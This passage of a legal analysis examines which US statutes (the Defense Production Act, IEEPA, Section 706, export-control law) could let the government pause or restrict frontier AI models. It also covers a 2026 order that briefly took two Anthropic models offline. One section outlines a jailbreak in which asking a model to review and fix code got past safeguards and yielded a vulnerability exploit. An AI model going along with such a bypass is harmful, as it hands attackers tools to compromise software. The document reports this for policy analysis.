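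Congress could also move a presidential pause into the category where the president's power is weakest. If it passed a licensing law that required a decision within 60 days, a president could not leave every application unanswered for a year. A vote against giving the president a pause power would also hurt his case, as the 1947 vote against a seizure power hurt Truman's. The bills now before Congress are weaker evidence of opposition, because Congress has not voted them down.

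### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It has since let several parts expire, leaving three titles. The expired parts include the seizure power that Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome and, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, powers to settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans.

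Title I contains the Defense Production Act's coercive powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two kinds. First, the government can make a company fill defense orders ahead of all others. If the Navy ordered computing time from Acme, Acme would have to serve the Navy before its other customers. Agencies use this priority power regularly, including for software. Second, the government can require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. It rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts have said little about how far these broader powers go.

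Title III lets a president fund industry through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. A president could not use it to stop a training run, but could pay for equipment that would make a pause easier to enforce, such as chips that record how their owners use them. Recent spending shows how broadly presidents interpret "national defense". Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. The government could reasonably argue that if a pipeline counts as national defense, so does preventing an AI-enabled attack.

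Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president gather information, and President Biden used that power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Section 4.2 required developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, on how they protected the model weights, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another president could revive the reporting duty without new legislation and would learn who was training what. The duty would not amount to licensing, however, because a developer could file its report and start the run without waiting for an answer.

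Title VII also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement so medical suppliers could coordinate their pandemic response. Frontier developers might use one to delay their largest training runs together, which would ease the legal difficulty Amodei sees in coordination between companies. The government would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs, and a developer that refused to join could keep training.

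### Whether allocation could become a ban

Acme's 30,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. If the government directed Acme to use 20,000 of them for military research on detecting pathogens, the run would take more than nine months on the remaining 10,000. This would be a true allocation, because the government would have a defense use for the chips and the delay would be a side effect. But the government would have to pay for the computing time, and Acme could rent other chips unless the government took those too.

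A rule that nobody may use chips for a run above 10²⁶ operations would be much closer to a ban. The government has a close precedent for such a rule. In November 1951 the National Production Authority, which administered the wartime allocations, prohibited companies from making color television sets for general sale, to save scarce materials. CBS, whose color sets were selling poorly, complied. Government lawyers could argue that if a president may attach conditions to the use of copper, he or she may do the same for chips.

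The argument has a serious weakness. The television order saved materials for military production, while a pause would leave chips idle or send them to other civilian work. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the findings the act requires before a president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its defense needs otherwise without causing appreciable hardship in that market. Advanced chips might well be scarce, but these findings concern the military's need for them, and the reason for a pause is the danger of what developers would make with them.

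Title I also forbids hoarding materials that the president has designated as scarce. President Trump used this provision for masks and ventilators in March 2020. It prohibits accumulating more than a business reasonably needs, so it might apply to a company with warehouses full of unused chips, but Acme would argue that it was using all of its chips.

A court would probably accept an allocation that slowed Acme down if the government had a real defense use for the chips. An industry-wide ban on training would probably fail. It would also run into the major questions doctrine, because the government would have to argue that Congress gave it the power to halt an entire industry by using the word "allocate".

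### The threat against Anthropic

The government came closest to using Title I against an AI developer in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Hegseth wanted Anthropic to provide more, whereas a pause would require developers to do less, but both would depend on how much the statute authorizes.

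Rozenshtein's answer depends on what the Pentagon was demanding. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits on use, the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, because the weights would not change. Anthropic could argue that the limits were part of its service and that it did not sell Claude without them to anyone. Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, though the department can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither argument was a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

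A demand to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the government can use the act to make a company supply things it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that if Congress meant this, it should have said so clearly. His argument would also help Acme challenge a pause, because a power to forbid a company to make its ordinary product is at least as drastic, and the act does not clearly grant that either.

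AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* cites experts who considered the threatened use unprecedented. According to Lawfare, by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. No court therefore ruled on the DPA question. Bullock expected that if the government issued an order, Anthropic would comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The maximum fine for ignoring an order under Title I is only $10,000, but a willful violation can also bring up to a year in prison.

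### Whether the act is in force

As of December 5, 2026, most of the DPA is in force but will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from September 30 as part of a stopgap funding bill. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law 28 days before the end of the fiscal year, which puts the signing on September 2. A few sections never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. These include the section on voluntary agreements but not the priority and allocation powers.

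Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, but let it lapse in 1990–91 and again in the fall of 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, the 2025 lapse probably affected government contractors mainly by interrupting the priority system. A pause based on Title I would be hard to enforce during a similar lapse.

Congress also has some leverage over how presidents use the act because the act needs renewal. After Hegseth's threat, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of trying to "extort American companies". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that she and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the act this way would destroy its bipartisan support. A House bill that cleared committee 41–0 in April would extend the act to 2031. It would also limit Title I to declared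 national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. This limit would be modest in practice because a president can declare a national emergency simply by signing a declaration.

### IEEPA and its foreign element

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents use mainly for sanctions, includes the word "prohibit", which does not appear in the allocation clause in Title I of the Defense Production Act. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, a president may block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

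These conditions make IEEPA a poor basis for a domestic pause. If officials fear that Acme will lose control of its own model, the threat originates inside the United States. A fear that Chinese spies will steal the weights would make the threat look more foreign, but the order would still need a foreign interest in the property. If a Japanese investment firm owned a tenth of Acme, that stake might qualify, because sanctions rules define an interest very broadly and include indirect ones. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from them. But a court might still reject the idea that one foreign shareholder gives the president control over everything a company does.

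The act applies more naturally to foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order also relied on it, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computers to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It also considers a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology, but finds it a poor fit for restricting access to American models because the order's drafters were concerned with imports.

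The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and strengthened in 1994, also limits IEEPA. It bars a president from using the act to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", directly or indirectly. The statute's examples include publications, films and compact disks, and the exemption applies whatever the format. It does not cover some items that the government controls for export under other laws. Rinehart expected the amendment to make it hard to shut down computer programs and communication services.

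In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to restrict TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly under the amendment, because users exchanged films, photographs and other informational materials through the app. An AI developer could make a similar argument about weights it has published for anyone to download, but it would have to persuade the court that a file of numbers is informational. A chatbot's answers would be harder to protect, because the Treasury applies the exemption only to material that exists before the transaction, and the model composes each answer on request. The amendment would not protect a training run that stayed in Ohio, since Acme would be neither importing nor exporting anything.

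### What the tariff ruling means for a pause

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the act's grant of power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress treats regulating and taxing as separate powers, and that the government could not identify a statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the act's first 48 years.

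On wording alone, the act supports a pause more clearly than a tariff, because its text includes the power to forbid transactions and a president would not have to stretch the word "regulate". But Roberts described the act's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or for controlling domestic actors "engaged in foreign commerce". Acme's chips and staff are in Ohio, so its lawyers would quote that description to challenge a halt to training. The description would help them less if the order covered only sales to customers abroad.

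The justices' disagreement over method would probably matter little to Acme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), Justice Kagan and two others in the majority thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough, without the major questions doctrine. On either approach, the text requires a foreign property interest. The three dissenters, who would have upheld the tariffs, might be more receptive to a pause that the president defended on national security grounds.

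### Declaring an emergency, and closing communications

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency but gives the president no separate power over computing. A declaration makes available powers in more than a hundred other statutes, and the president must name the ones he is using. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers. The emergency that President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979 is still in effect.

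Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the statute that comes closest to letting a president shut down computer networks. It lets the president close or take over radio stations in a proclaimed national emergency. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States, he may do the same to facilities for "wire communication". Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and no president has used it against the internet.

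The definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable. A government lawyer could argue that it covers a data center that sends a model's answers to customers. The definition fits training less well, because the chips are mostly calculating and the signals between them need not leave the building. A developer could disconnect the data center from outside networks and continue training. A president would also have to proclaim a threat of war, which would be hard to justify on the basis of a company's next model, and the government would owe compensation for whatever it closed.

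### How courts treat emergency claims

Judges usually decide what the statute lets the president do about an emergency, and rarely question whether one exists. In *Learning Resources*, the government argued that courts could not review the president's emergency declaration, and the majority struck down the tariffs without deciding whether trade deficits were an emergency.

Presidents sometimes win without clear statutory authority. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, part of the deal that freed the hostages. No statute authorized the suspension, but the Court relied on related laws and on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements. A president who had agreed with China to pause frontier training in both countries would cite this case. But Congress has no comparable history of letting presidents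 halt a domestic industry to carry out a deal, and the majority in *Learning Resources* called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow".

An unlawful order can stay in force for months before the courts end it. The courts took only 55 days to reach a final ruling on Truman's seizure, but the worldwide tariffs of April 2025 lasted until February 2026 because the lower courts let them continue during the appeals. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted many evictions under a 1944 public health law. The Supreme Court did not end that moratorium until August 2021, when it found the law too weak a basis for it in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. At that pace, a six-month pause on AI training could end before the Court ruled on it. An early injunction would help Acme only if the appeals court left it in place.

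| Power | What it reaches | What it does not reach | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's own constitutional powers | An attack in progress, including one by a rogue model | Ordinary training by private companies | Until the attack ends |
| DPA Title I: priorities and allocation | Defense orders for computing time; probably the diversion of some chips | Probably not a general ban on training | Until December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |
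| DPA Title III: financial incentives | Loans, purchases and subsidies | Any order to stop work | Until December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |
| DPA Title VII: information | Reports on training, tests and security | A duty to wait for approval | Until December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |
| DPA Title VII: voluntary agreements | A coordinated delay among willing developers | Developers that refuse to join | Five years, renewable; the power itself does not expire |
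| IEEPA | Transactions with a foreign property interest, such as sales to foreign customers | A purely domestic run; the import or export of informational materials | One year, renewable by the president without limit |
| National Emergencies Act | The use of emergency powers in other statutes | Anything those statutes do not cover | One year, renewable by the president without limit |
| Section 706, radio | Radio stations and some transmitting devices | Computing | While the proclaimed emergency lasts |
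| Section 706, wire | Cable communications in a war or threat of war; arguably online access to models | Probably not training inside a data center | Up to six months after the war or threat ends |

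## The 2026 export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the basis of its controls on civilian technology with military uses, to take two frontier models off the market. It did not use the Defense Production Act or declare an emergency. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it.

### From release to shutdown

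Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had heavy safeguards. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of wording requests (a "jailbreak") that got past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

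At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, which are much heavier than those under the Defense Production Act. A willful violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

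Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Lutnick eased the order on June 26 with a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic provide Mythos to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Fable stayed offline. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he based the withdrawal on Anthropic's promises to look for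 and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort.

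Anthropic described a much smaller problem. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Fable found some software vulnerabilities this way, and in one case wrote code to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic tried could produce the exploit. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

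These tests come from the company with the most to lose, but they are specific, and Lutnick's letter gave no technical details to rebut them. They are good evidence that the Amazon researchers extracted nothing unusually dangerous, but they don't rule out that a more persistent attacker could have used the same opening to get something worse, which may have been what worried officials. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July by saying it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

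### The letter and the two provisions behind it

A company normally learns whether it needs an export license by looking up its product and destination in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS publishes. In an is-informed letter, BIS privately notifies one company that it now needs a license, and the requirement takes effect at once. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and BIS published a general rule on advanced chips that October. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

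BIS had no working entry on its list for a model like Fable. The Biden administration had created one in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 for unpublished model weights from training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a policy of not enforcing it. Even if BIS had enforced the rule, it would not have covered customers' access to a running model.

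Lutnick cited two provisions to support the letter. One, section 744.22 of the regulations, allows BIS to require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. That fits a fear that Chinese military hackers would use Fable, but it is a poor basis for cutting off a hospital in Oslo. The government's best reply is that the rule covers diversion, and a Chinese officer could open an account in Oslo under a false name. But the order did not restrict Americans, and the same officer could pose as one.

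Section 744.22 also made the order harsher than a license requirement might sound, because BIS reviews applications under that section with a presumption of denial. Anthropic could apply for a license but had little reason to expect one.

Lutnick's other authority was section 4817 of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA. It expressly lets the Secretary impose interim controls by informing a person that a license is required, but it covers only "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process, what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, and whether other companies' models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to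 the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Kessler testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was comparing is-informed letters with ordinary license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His reasoning may hold for section 744.22, which does not mention other agencies, but it is weak for section 4817, which requires an interagency process before any control, interim or permanent. If that process had not identified frontier models as an emerging technology, section 4817 gave Lutnick no power over them.

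### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Suppose Acme employs Marie, a French engineer who lives in Ohio on a work visa. Under ECRA, Acme exports an item by sending it out of the United States. It also exports technology or source code by releasing either to a foreign person inside the country, such as Marie. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats the release as a shipment to that person's home country, in this case France.

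BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either. If Acme gives Marie a copy of its weights, it has probably released technology to her. Giving her a password that she uses to open the file would have the same effect. But if she types a question into Acme's chatbot, the model computes the answer on Acme's servers, and she sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. A customer in Paris is in much the same position, because only the answer crosses the border.

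BIS itself used to take this view. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which a foreigner's remote use of cloud software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the order came out. The Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

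In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending in June. A vote by one chamber is weak evidence of what an older law means, because members may only have wanted to remove doubt. But together with the bureau's own statements, the vote makes the government's reading hard to defend.

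Commerce could argue that access to a model indirectly gives away its technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review counters this argument by comparing chatbot access to sharing object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source code, yet 15 C.F.R. § 734.13 excludes object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make chatbot access one.

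That exclusion might even protect a transfer of weights. A file of weights is no easier to read than object code, so Acme could argue that Marie may have a copy as long as she and the file stay in Ohio. The Diffusion Rule dealt with this by listing weights as technology, but BIS was no longer enforcing the rule.

Rozenshtein raised another theory, under which some of Fable's answers might themselves be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and the control list includes some software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote a crucial part of such software for a hacker in Minsk, that answer might qualify. This theory avoids the problem with "release", because the hacker plainly receives the answer. But it would not cover a lease summary written for a tenant in Madrid, so it supports requiring filters for certain answers more strongly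 than it supports banning all foreign use. Rozenshtein argued that to justify the ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work well enough. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

Writing on June 15, the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". The Harvard Law Review called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain, but both doubted that remote use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein mainly meant that export law gave the government a serious argument, unlike the law behind the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. His assessment is fair for the weights and for foreign employees who work with them directly. For ordinary customers, the letter's wording and the bureau's past statements favor the Harvard Law Review's doubts.

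### The exception for published software

Export rules do not cover most software that its owner has released to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. If a company posts its model's weights for anyone to download, they generally fall outside the rules, even if a Chinese military laboratory downloads them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that even the Diffusion Rule's licensing requirement exempted such open-weight models, because nobody can control their spread after publication.

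The Harvard Law Review sees the exception as a plausible defense for Anthropic. The defense seems doubtful at first, because Anthropic sold only access and had published neither the weights nor the code, but the government's theory strengthens it. If answering a customer's question releases the model, Anthropic had already released Fable to the general public, which looks much like publishing it. The argument would not help with Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

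The exception also gives developers a strange incentive to publish their weights, because a company that does so usually needs no license, while one that keeps its weights secret and filters every request may need one. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, so a licensing system built on export law would often not cover the releases that are hardest to control.

### What a court could review

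Anthropic would have had trouble bringing an ordinary challenge to the order. A company usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act when an agency acts unreasonably or exceeds its powers, but Congress exempted almost everything Commerce does under ECRA from that act (50 U.S.C. § 4821). So Commerce did not have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments, and a court could not apply the usual "arbitrary and capricious" test. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agency decisions on exports.

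A company can still sue by arguing that an official acted completely outside the statute, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass". The challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the law.

Section 4817 contains a specific prohibition because it incorporates IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review overlooks this when it describes export law as free of that exemption. By citing section 4817, Lutnick gave his opponents an argument they would not have had if he had cited only section 744.22. They would still have had to convince a judge that the exemption covers a model or its answers.

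Courts are more willing to hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA employee sued after the agency dismissed him because he was gay. The Supreme Court held that courts could not review the director's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but could hear the employee's constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them. Anthropic could likewise have argued that the order restricted speech, denied it a fair hearing or punished it for its dispute with the Pentagon. National security would not have kept the retaliation claim out of court, since in August a federal judge in California upheld such a claim over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

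Anthropic could also have left the models on and waited for a penalty. ECRA gives a company a formal hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, and a defendant in a criminal trial could argue that answering questions is not exporting. But few executives would risk 20 years in prison to test a legal theory, so a legally doubtful letter can be as effective as a sound one.

### The Legion lawsuit

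The only direct challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its product depended on Fable, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company could not recover the competitive ground it lost during a suspension.

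According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. It asked the judge to cancel the order and to block enforcement in the meantime. The exemption in section 4821 was a serious obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. Legion's argument that Fable and its outputs were informational materials was more promising, because section 4817 protects those materials.

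Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, described the issue as whether an agency may shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". If Legion had continued, the government would probably have asked the judge to dismiss the case because there was no longer an order to block. Legion could have replied that courts sometimes decide such cases when the government's action ends too quickly for full review and may be repeated. Lutnick's statement that he had the right to restore the controls would have supported that reply.

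### Why an export order cannot stop training

Even if the government's reading of ECRA is right, the act covers only transfers abroad or to foreign persons. If Acme trains a new model in Ohio and only citizens and permanent residents work with the weights, Acme exports nothing, so Commerce can't require a license. In export law, the phrase "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's letter means a transfer within a foreign country.

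The June 12 order left Anthropic free to train its next model. Anthropic could also have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them, so the worldwide shutdown resulted as much from a gap in its account system as from the law. A developer that checked passports could comply with an identical order and keep its American customers, though it might lose many others who did not want to send identification.

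An export order could still slow training. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and Commerce could send Acme a letter forbidding it to show them its weights or source code. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could keep away some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce would have more power over a training run in another country, because Acme would have to export its code and the finished weights would be outside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control foreigners' use of American models from abroad, but American staff could still train a model in Ohio without an export license.

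## Informal pressure and retaliation against a single company

The government can sometimes delay a model without an export order or any other legal power, because a developer may agree to wait when an official asks. If the developer agrees only because it fears punishment, the request works much like a license requirement. But no statute sets a standard or deadline for the official, and there may be no written decision for a judge to review.

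### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump issued an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for frontier developers. The order included a disclaimer that the relevant section did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer does not stop officials from using their powers under other laws, such as export law. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several senators have written to ask what it contains.

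OpenAI had already delayed a launch by then. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, while Fable was still offline. At the government's request, it instead gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach a general release as fast as it could. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

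The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, argues that this amounts to licensing, though no single step created a licensing system. In its view, officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. The export order showed other developers what could happen if they refused. The center also objects to the secrecy, which could let a president clear one company's model quickly because his family had invested in it. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos.

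The government can reasonably argue that this was cooperation. No law required OpenAI to wait, and the company described the limited launch as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Federal agencies know about classified threats that a company cannot test for, and a short delay gives trusted partners time to repair their software before attackers can use the model. Officials would also struggle to do their jobs if they needed a statute to raise each concern.

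The weak point in this case is David Sacks's account of the Fable dispute. He described the export order as following Anthropic's refusal of a request. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI could reasonably have expected a similar order if it refused. But OpenAI may have agreed with the officials' concerns, so the sequence does not prove that it gave in to a threat.

### How courts tell persuasion from a threat

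Officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book wholesaler lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it thanked the wholesaler in advance for cooperating and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the wholesaler had done. The wholesaler stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the wholesaler was legally free to ignore the lists.

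The Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). According to the NRA, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. She allegedly offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups, especially the NRA. All nine justices agreed that the NRA could sue because, if the allegations were true, Vullo had used her power over insurers to punish the NRA for its views on guns.

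Lower courts had developed four factors for such cases, and the Supreme Court used them as a guide in *Vullo*. A court considers the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences. No factor decides the case alone, and a threat need not be explicit.

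Suppose a Commerce official phones Acme a week before a launch, shares evidence of a flaw that government testers found, and asks for a two-week delay so that hospitals can patch their software. A court would probably call this persuasion. If the official adds that Anthropic also thought it could refuse, the request starts to look like a threat, even though the official has named no penalty.

The public evidence on whether the government coerced OpenAI over GPT-5.6 is mixed. Nobody has published the request, so its tone is unknown, and there is no public sign that officials mentioned a penalty. But the Commerce Department had just claimed power over a competitor's models. The legal weakness of that claim would not help the government much, because the Rhode Island commission's notices were coercive even though the commission itself could not punish anyone. OpenAI also changed its plans at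 the last moment, although a company persuaded by the evidence would do the same.

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing a model is speech. If it is not, Acme could not use the two cases to challenge pressure over a launch date, unless the official was really punishing Acme for something it had said. Without a speech claim, Acme would have to argue that the official had no statutory power to carry out the threat.

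A developer that gives in is also unlikely to sue, since it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Its customers would struggle to sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued federal officials for pressuring platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that the users lacked standing because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgment, was likely to cause them future harm. A start-up waiting for GPT-5.6 would likewise have to show that government pressure, rather than OpenAI's own judgment, was likely to keep the model from it.

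### The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic

Anthropic sued over a dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its long-standing bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

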